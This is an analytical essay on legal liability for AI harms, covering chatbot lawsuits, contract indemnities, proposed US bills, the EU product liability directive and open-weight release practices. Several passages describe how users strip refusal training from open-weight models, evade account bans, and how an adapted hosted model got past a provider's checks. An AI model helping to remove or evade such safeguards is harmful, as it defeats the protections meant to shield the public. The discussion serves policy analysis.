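| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI promises direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return | The Tumbler Ridge shooting and a summons from Canadian ministers |

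Most of these changes are safer design or screening, the two responses that count as investment in safety. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o are withdrawals instead. OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

The dates show that these companies acted after people sued them, but not that the lawsuits were the cause. OpenAI can't have developed its plans of 26 August in the few hours after the Raines sued, although it may have chosen to publish them that day because of the lawsuit. A company can also act because it expects to be sued, in which case the change comes first and looks voluntary. Meta made similar changes at about the same time after a news report, so bad publicity can produce them too. Both restrictions on Grok came before St. Clair's lawsuit, so the investigations and the outcry are better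 explanations for them, although xAI may also have expected lawsuits.

It is even harder to tell when OpenAI changed its policy on reporting users to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago" (O'Leary, 2026). The old criteria had in effect required signs of a target, a method and a time, which a user may never mention. Under the new policy, she said, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked the company exactly when it had made the change and got no answer. If the change came in autumn 2025, the Raine lawsuit could have contributed to it, but the shooting couldn't have, because it happened later.

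The Logic reports that OpenAI made the letter's other promises after a meeting with ministers, who had threatened to legislate unless it made changes. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, objected that OpenAI had not said how it would carry out its promises and that nobody could enforce them. A court order or settlement can include a monitor, as New York City's settlements with gun dealers did.

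Better evidence would come from the companies' internal documents, which plaintiffs can demand before trial. Emails might show that a safety team asked for parental controls in 2024 but got the money only after the Raines sued. Economists could also compare companies that were sued with similar ones that weren't, but a clean comparison is unlikely because there are so few large chatbot companies and they all follow the same cases.

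Even proof that lawsuits caused the changes wouldn't show that fewer people were hurt. A teenager can lie about his age or open an account without his parents knowing, and Van Rootselaar got around a ban by opening another account. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer bad answers in conversations about mental health emergencies. That is a large improvement, but injuries also depend on what users do after they get an answer.

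### Moving liability by contract

A provider's contracts can pass the cost of a lawsuit to the deployer. OpenAI's 2025 business terms require a customer that builds an application on its models to cover OpenAI's losses if somebody sues over that application. OpenAI protects the customer against claims that OpenAI's services infringe copyright or other intellectual property. It generally limits what it owes a customer to the customer's fees from the previous 12 months.

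Suppose a software company pays $20,000 a year for access to a model and sells a dosing assistant to clinics. The assistant gives a wrong answer and a patient suffers $5 million of harm. Even if the model caused the error, the software company can recover only about $20,000 from the provider. If the patient sues the provider instead, the provider can require the software company to cover the cost.

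The patient never agreed to these terms, so they don't stop her from suing the provider. If the software company has only $500,000, it can cover only that much of the provider's losses, and the provider could owe the other $4.5 million. A contract therefore protects a provider best against harm caused by large, solvent customers, as DuPont was for its suppliers of paint ingredients. A provider with many small customers still has a reason to care about what they build.

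Contracts can also require precautions. Anthropic's revised 2025 usage policy requires businesses in areas such as medicine, law and insurance to have a qualified professional review a model's output before it reaches the public, and to say that they are using AI. The company said these rules apply to services for consumers and not to dealings between businesses, so an assistant sold to clinics might fall outside them. Such rules make deployers invest in safety if the provider enforces them, but otherwise they mainly allow the provider to blame the deployer.

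OpenAI has used its terms as a defence against users too. In its response to the Raine lawsuit, it pointed out that Adam had needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and that its terms forbid users to get around its safeguards. This argument may reduce OpenAI's share of the fault, but a rule that the company knows many teenagers break is a poor substitute for a design that protects them. OpenAI began estimating users' ages two months after its response.

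Identity checks make contracts easier to enforce. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most capable models through the API. Such checks deter customers who fear being traced and help the provider notice when a banned customer comes back. They do less to prevent misuse by the anonymous users of a respectable company's product.

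Insurers are trying to leave some of this risk with their customers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general business liability policies to exclude injuries arising from generative AI. An insurer can exclude all such injuries or only some kinds, such as defamation. A deployer whose policy excludes them all may be unable to pay for an accident, so the victim is more likely to sue the provider.

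Providers have trouble buying enough insurance themselves. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies. Insurance helped in Texas because insurers charged careless drillers more, but an insurer that excludes AI altogether does not offer careful deployers a lower premium.

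### Who can take which precautions

Only the provider can change the hosted model, for instance by training it to stop confirming a user's delusions. The provider can also see patterns that no single deployer can, such as one fraudster using ten applications built on the same model.

The deployer knows more than the provider about how the model is being used. A company selling a dosing assistant can check that its users are nurses, compare each answer with the patient's weight and other medicines, and require a second person to approve a dangerous dose. The provider sees only a question about morphine and can't tell whether it comes from a nurse or from someone planning to poison a person. If courts held the provider alone responsible, it might refuse the question, even though the deployer could have made the answer safe.

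Some precautions require both the provider and the deployer to act. OpenAI lets deployers tag each request with a coded identifier for the end user who made it. If one person tries to plan an attack, OpenAI can then ask the deployer to block that person instead of shutting down the whole application. This works only if the deployer sends the codes and knows who its users are. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. That protects confidential information, such as patients' records, but leaves the provider with little to examine after an accident.

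The companies behind ChatGPT, Character.AI and Grok each control the model and deal with the public, so lawsuits against them can put pressure on a company that can take most of the precautions. In lawsuits involving API customers, courts will have to divide responsibility between companies that can take different precautions, as they did in asbestos and paint cases.

### Proposals for new liability rules

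In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI. He argues that training and deploying such systems is an abnormally dangerous activity, like using explosives. Because a developer may be unable to pay the damages after a catastrophe (the judgment-proof problem), he would make it pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

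Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying $1 trillion in damages. If courts add $10 billion of punitive damages after the smaller accident, the 1 percent chance of that accident adds $100 million to the developer's expected liability, which gives it the right incentive before either event happens. Weil would combine this with compulsory insurance, so that developers could pay the smaller awards.

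The plan would be hard for courts to apply, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an error by a factor of ten would change the award by billions. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in this example they are 100 times the compensation. The developer might also escape the punitive damages by preventing the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil tries to address this by basing the award on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both.

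Strict liability also raises prices and encourages a provider to drop useful but risky customers, which is partly why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. Weil would reply that courts don't know which precautions a developer should take, while a strictly liable developer has a reason to find out. That is a good argument for using strict liability to encourage research into new safeguards, since a court can hardly find a company negligent for failing to invent one.

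The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would resolve the dispute over whether AI systems are products by defining them as products. People could then sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

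That last rule would help the software company in the dosing example, which could no longer lose everything over a fault it couldn't have detected. But if it also stopped providers from demanding indemnities from careless deployers, it would remove one reason for deployers to be careful. Courts would have to decide which limits are unreasonable. The bill's definition of a product would matter less in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where much of the argument is about a duty to warn the police.

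Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its model to serve a client and the model makes a mistake. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how it tested the model, what the model is supposed to do and where it fails, and keep them up to date. A developer that had been reckless or dishonest would lose the protection.

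A safe harbour makes sense here, because professionals usually have insurance and can check an answer before acting on it. Doctors who fear malpractice claims buy safer medical devices, and they might choose safer models too. The required documents would help them compare models. But the bill rewards a developer for describing a weakness even if the developer doesn't fix it. A hospital with a choice of good models can press a developer to fix a serious fault, but a small clinic whose software vendor chose the model probably can't. The protection also wouldn't apply to the Raine, Adams or Tumbler Ridge cases, because the users in those cases dealt with ChatGPT directly rather than through a professional.

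In September 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses the models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks and other harm. Keeping users liable is a good idea because it gives them a reason to stay careful. Criminal liability is riskier, because a provider that feared prosecution over cyberattacks might react as Craigslist did and withdraw a lawful service, such as helping people defend computers against attacks. A clearly defined crime, such as releasing a model without the required tests or hiding a known danger, would be less likely to make providers withdraw lawful services.

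### When to monitor, charge more or drop customers

Suppose a provider is liable for its customers' misuse. It makes $100 a year from each account before paying any damages, and monitoring an account costs $10. The table shows its best response to three kinds of customer.

| Kind of customer | Expected damages without monitoring | Expected damages with monitoring | Provider's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
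| Low risk | $4 | $2 | Keep the account and charge about $4 more |
| Risky, but monitoring works well | $60 | $20 | Monitor, which leaves $70 instead of $40 |
| Very risky, and monitoring works badly | $250 | $150 | Drop the account, unless it will pay at least $60 more |

The last two rows may explain why two companies responded differently to lawsuits over teenagers. Character.AI said that under-18s were less than a tenth of its users. Its product was long, emotional conversation, which is hard to make safe for a lonely child, and it stopped offering this to under-18s, much as DuPont gave up the implant business. ChatGPT also helps with homework and ordinary questions, so OpenAI had more to lose by excluding teenagers and could restrict only the dangerous conversations. This is only a guess at the companies' reasons, and Character.AI also faced a bill that would have forced it to make the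 change.

Higher prices are a poor way to stop deliberate misuse, because a fraudster who doesn't expect to be caught will usually pay them. When xAI limited Grok's image tool to paying users, it gained payment records that might identify an abuser, but anyone willing to pay could keep making the images. Five days later, it blocked the edits themselves. Millions of people also use chatbots for free, and a company can't start charging them to cover the harm they do without losing many of them.

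Raising prices makes more sense for solvent businesses whose accidents are rare and hard to prevent. A hospital can pay a few cents more per request, and it will still be careful if it remains liable for its own mistakes. With small, uninsured deployers, the provider gains more by inspecting their safeguards or requiring insurance, and by offering a discount to those that agree, as Shell did with its pesticide distributors.

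The incentive to avoid knowledge could also stop a provider from monitoring. Suppose misuse of a model would injure 100 people a year, and the provider would have to pay in 10 percent of the cases, or ten. Monitoring prevents half of the injuries. But the provider now has logs of the warning signs it saw, so it has to pay in 30 percent of the remaining 50 cases, or 15, which increases its bill by half. A provider that foresaw this would monitor less, or offer more customers a service that keeps no records.

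If the court in the Tumbler Ridge cases holds OpenAI liable only because its staff had seen the account, other providers will learn that it is legally safer not to review accounts. If it dismisses the cases because OpenAI had no duty to anyone outside the conversation, providers will have little legal reason to act on what they see. A duty to monitor with reasonable care, similar to opioid distributors' duty to look for suspicious orders, would avoid both problems, as long as it protected providers that monitored carefully but still missed an attacker.

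## Open-weight models: liability after control is given up

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor users or recall the model, so liability can only affect the precautions it takes before release. The prospect of paying damages is a weak incentive to take them, because victims will usually struggle to trace the harm to the developer or to collect from it. The European Union's new product liability law makes some lawsuits against developers easier, but it deals better with accidents than with deliberate misuse and exempts some free software.

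### Precautions before release

A developer can first make an open-weight model safer when choosing the training data. If a model is trained without information on how to make a pathogen, that knowledge is hard to add later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data and then tried to train the knowledge back in. The model withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods that developers apply later.

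Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it may also remove useful abilities. A model trained on less material about pathogens may be less help to a vaccine researcher.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove this training cheaply, and they can switch off any separate filter that comes with the weights. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, so far with limited success. Weak safeguards still help prevent accidents, because many users have no reason to remove them, such as a company building a dosing assistant.

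Since the safeguards may not last, a developer also has to test the most dangerous version that somebody else could make. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like the original developer's. Few ordinary users can alter a large model, but they can download a version that a professional team has altered and republished. The developer can't choose which of these groups gets the model, so Tse and colleagues recommend stricter danger thresholds than for a hosted model. Under their framework, the developer can fully release a model that passes, should restrict or stage the release of one in the middle range, and should hold back one that crosses a "red line".

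These early precautions are worth more for open-weight models because mistakes last longer. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would do $50 million of harm a month, and a $20 million test would reveal it before release. If an API provider could fix the flaw within a month, testing first would prevent only $5 million of expected harm, so the test wouldn't be worth its cost. If the weights were public and people used the flawed copies for 20 months, the test would prevent $100 million of expected harm. But a developer that cares only about damages will pay for the test only if it expects to be liable for at least a fifth of that harm.

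### Obstacles to deterrence

Victims may well recover less than a fifth of their losses, because they first have to identify which of many models was involved. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the hosting site Hugging Face alone had over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is so hard to prove that a particular model was involved. Developers can put a hidden fingerprint in the weights to help investigators recognise copies, but a determined user can defeat it.

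Courts have occasionally helped victims who couldn't identify the manufacturer. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES sue several of its manufacturers, each of which would pay in proportion to its market share. Those companies had all made the same drug, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are. Under a market-share rule, a developer that had filtered its training data would pay as much per download as one that hadn't. API providers are usually easier to identify because they keep logs.

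Someone may also have altered the model before it caused harm. In another 1980 case, a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because manufacturers don't have to design machines whose safety features are impossible to bypass. In 1998 the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people against removing a guard. Courts in other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration, and AI developers can plainly foresee that people will alter their models.

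API providers face a milder version of this problem. Customers can adapt some hosted models, and Williams and colleagues cite research in which an adapted model got past the provider's checks. But the altered model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can test it or shut it down. The provider will therefore find it harder to argue that the alteration was beyond its control.

Users who can't pay damages are a problem for both open-weight developers and API providers, but only API providers can require insurance or turn away customers who won't identify themselves.

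Foreign developers are harder to sue, and several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. An American court may not have jurisdiction over a developer that only put its model on a website Americans can visit. If an American victim does sue and win, she has to find the developer's assets in the United States or persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. A Chinese API provider with American customers at least has payments that a court might seize, and the authorities could block its service. Blocking an open-weight developer's website would achieve little once people had copied the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore describes the management of open-weight models as an "area of mutual interest" between countries.

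Manufacturers in Hay and Spier's analysis add expected damages to the price, but a developer that gives its model away can't do that. It can only bear the cost, make the model safer or stop publishing. Suppose publishing is worth $30 million a year to a company because it attracts customers to a paid service and outside programmers improve the model. If expected damages were $10 million a year, the company would still publish, but at $40 million it would stop unless it could reduce them cheaply. Free chatbots have a similar problem, but their providers can limit use or show advertisements.

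### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product whether people install it or use it online, while American courts are still debating whether software is a product. A manufacturer is liable, even if it was careful, when its product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive explicitly covers AI systems but doesn't mention model weights, and it excludes bare information such as "mere source code". Once weights are part of a working product, courts will probably treat them as software.

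The new rules also make defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the harm. This helps a patient who knows which model gave the wrong dose, but not someone who can't find out which model an anonymous attacker used.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but purely financial losses and invasions of privacy aren't covered. So a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written fraud can't claim, and neither can a hospital whose computers a criminal disables with a model's help.

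#### Component makers and modified models

If a defective model makes a dosing assistant defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the software company that built the assistant. If the software company is bankrupt, the developer has to pay everything, much as it would under residual liability. A licence can't take away the patient's claim, but the developer has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design rather than the model. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, the developer would likewise be liable alongside the car manufacturer if an AI driving system made a car hit somebody.

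A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it becomes liable as a manufacturer. The original developer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. But this defence doesn't cover modifications within the developer's control, which under the directive include those it authorises or consents to. A licence that lets anybody modify the model might count as consent. If courts read it that way, developers will have a reason to write licences that forbid removing safeguards, although this won't stop anyone who is determined to remove them.

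The definition of a substantial modification could also discourage careful planning. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a change is substantial only if it increases or alters the danger and the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee it. Under a literal reading, a developer that lists every likely change in its risk assessment makes it harder to hold the people who make those changes liable as manufacturers. Courts may well reject that reading, since it would penalise the testing that open-weight models most need.

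Deliberate misuse mostly falls outside the directive. Courts are to judge a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, which one of the directive's explanatory recitals links to lawful behaviour. A model is therefore unlikely to be defective merely because it helped a poisoner. But if a hacker exploits a security flaw in the dosing assistant to change a patient's dose, the crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the assistant was already defective.

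#### The open-source exemption

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds such software into a product, that business alone is liable for the software's defects. A university that posts a research model online would normally qualify for the exemption, but a company might not.

An open-weight model may not count as open-source. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anybody may use, modify and redistribute. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code private, and some restrict use. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the Commission's Interoperable Europe site, has a different test, based mainly on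 whether the licence is free and the weights are public. A model could therefore count as open-source under one European law and not under another. The French consultancy inno3 finds that the EU's laws on AI, cybersecurity and product liability all use different criteria.

The other problem is whether the release is commercial. A free release can be, because the directive covers products that a company gives away in the course of business, such as in a sponsorship campaign. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid service seems to be doing something similar. Under the recitals, however, posting software on an open repository doesn't count as marketing it unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Under the EU's separate cybersecurity law, how a developer financed its software shouldn't determine whether the activity is commercial (Prighter's *Recital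 18* reproduces the text). A for-profit company might therefore qualify for the exemption if the release itself has no business purpose. Releases that promote a paid service probably don't qualify, but courts have yet to decide.

The table applies these rules to the dosing assistant, on the assumption that the weights count as software.

| What happens | Model's developer | Company that sells the assistant |
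|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a defective model to promote its paid service, and a software company builds the assistant on it | Probably liable | Liable |
| A university publishes the same model for research | Exempt | Liable |
| The software company retrains a sound model and makes it dangerous | Probably not liable, unless its licence counts as consent | Liable as a manufacturer |
| Somebody removes the model's safeguards and uses it to plan a poisoning | Probably not liable | Not involved |

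#### Foreign developers and national laws

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, they can sue a firm that stored and dispatched the product. These rules work better for physical goods than for downloads, which may have no importer. But a European company that builds a Chinese model into its own product is liable for the model's defects, so an injured patient can sue that company. This gives the company a reason to choose a safer model or ask the developer for test results, but it doesn't affect a criminal who downloads the model directly.

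EU directives take effect through national laws, which member states had to have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The draft repeated the exemption for non-commercial open-source software (McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies by itself, Austrian victims may have to rely on the older law until parliament acts.

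Models put on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, even if people keep using them for years. Victims of deliberate misuse will mostly have to claim negligence under national law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. The parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to revive the withdrawn rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

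### Regulating the people who modify models

Governments could also regulate the businesses and individuals who modify models, instead of leaving victims to sue them. Williams and colleagues compare imposing duties on these downstream developers, imposing duties on the original developer, and adding no new regulation beyond voluntary guidance and clearer tort law. They recommend that governments first issue guidance and require the original developer to plan for modifications, then regulate some downstream developers later if necessary.

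There are two main doubts about relying on tort law. Victims may be unable to prove carelessness because they know much less than developers about how a model works, and courts develop new rules slowly. Still, a downstream developer may be easier to hold liable than the original one. For example, a company that retrains a model for hospitals can foresee a dosing error more easily than the company that trained it for general use.

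Duties on the original developer are more promising for hosted models than for open-weight ones, because an API provider can limit how far customers retrain its models. Williams and colleagues concede that many such duties would be impractical for the latter. The developer could still test likely modifications before release and tell users which ones are dangerous, two of the measures they list.

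The proposal for downstream developers would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly change its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. They would have to register with an authority and show either that the modified model is safe enough or that they have taken steps to control the risk.

This would work for a software company with an address and a reputation, but not for an anonymous group that strips a model's safeguards on purpose, since such a group won't register. Authorities might have more success with the hosting sites where these groups publish their versions. A site can delete a dangerous model and suspend the account, although other copies may survive elsewhere. Williams and colleagues also warn that a company could set up a subsidiary to make modifications the rules forbid to the parent.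 Allied Chemical used a small contractor in much the same way to make Kepone.

### Redesign or withdrawal

Open-weight developers might respond to liability as firms in other industries have. They could redesign their models to resist known alterations, as Glock did with its pistols, or stop publishing weights, as polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

There are some signs that developers are redesigning open-weight models to make them safer. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered some dangerous material from their training data and made deliberately harmful versions to test how much they could help with biological and cyber attacks. The results suggested that the models added little danger compared with existing open-weight models, and OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to publish.

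The Chinese company Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Tse and colleagues report that security partners tested the model first, that Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and that it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI wrote its risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

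All three companies gave safety or misuse as a reason for their caution. Liability may still have mattered to them, since admitting to a fear of lawsuits could help future plaintiffs. But Glock changed its pistols while several governments were suing it over the same alteration, whereas the main lawsuits against AI companies concern hosted chatbots rather than open-weight models. Reputation and the threat of regulation could explain the developers' precautions just as well.

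Licences for open-weight models do address liability. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence, which Alibaba has also used for many of its Qwen models. Both licences disclaim liability for damages. Meta's Llama licences also require users to cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their use of the model. These terms shift costs without making the model safer. Like API contracts, they don't stop a victim from suing the developer, and Meta can't collect from users it can't identify.

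Making a safeguard more expensive to remove is also less useful for models than for pistols, unless the cost rises so far that nobody will pay it. Suppose a better design raises the cost of removal from $1,000 to $10,000. If 1,000 criminals each had to alter their own pistol, many would give up. With a model, one group can pay the $10,000 and give the altered model to the other 999. Filtering the training data is more promising because it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model.

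The clearest example of withdrawal came in July 2024, when Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. It later published such models under terms that gave European companies no right to use them. Its main concern seems to have been data protection law rather than product liability. Still, a developer can withdraw from one region through its licence, though it can't stop people there from downloading copies.

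The prediction that liability will make developers stop publishing open-weight models could still be right even though they continue to publish elsewhere, because they may expect to pay very little in damages. The new European product liability law could provide a better test. If liability matters to developers, more of them should exclude European users in their licences after December 2026, especially those that publish models to promote a paid service. Universities, which are probably exempt, would be a useful comparison group. A researcher would have to separate the law's effect from that of the AI Act, which also gives developers reasons to avoid Europe.

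### What withdrawal would cost

Open-weight models have benefits that a hosted service can't fully replace. Outside researchers can examine how a model works and check its developer's claims, and much safety research depends on this access. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. People can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and security teams can use it to defend their systems without depending on a few providers. Publishing weights also spreads control of the technology beyond a handful of companies and countries. Tse and colleagues list all of these benefits. Z.AI has an interest in promoting openness, but Tse and colleagues say the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

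The developer receives only a small part of these benefits, so heavy liability could make it withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Suppose publishing a model's weights creates $500 million in benefits, including $20 million for the developer, and $100 million in expected harm. Society gains $400 million if the weights are published. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $80 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights private.

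Under negligence, a developer that had tested the model properly would publish it. If the expected harm were $600 million instead, society would be better off without the release, but negligence law would prevent it only if courts treated the release itself as careless.

Withdrawal by American developers would also prevent less harm if users could switch to similar Chinese models. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a release by the danger it adds to what people can already get. But they note that small additions can accumulate over many releases. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

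A developer can give researchers and auditors full access to a model while keeping the weights from the public, or let security teams use it for a few months before everyone else. Both approaches preserve much of the outside scrutiny that open release allows, and give the developer time to find flaws while it can still fix them. They are less useful to a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own computers, or to programmers in poorer countries who have no connection to the developer. Courts could encourage gradual release by treating it as evidence of reasonable care.
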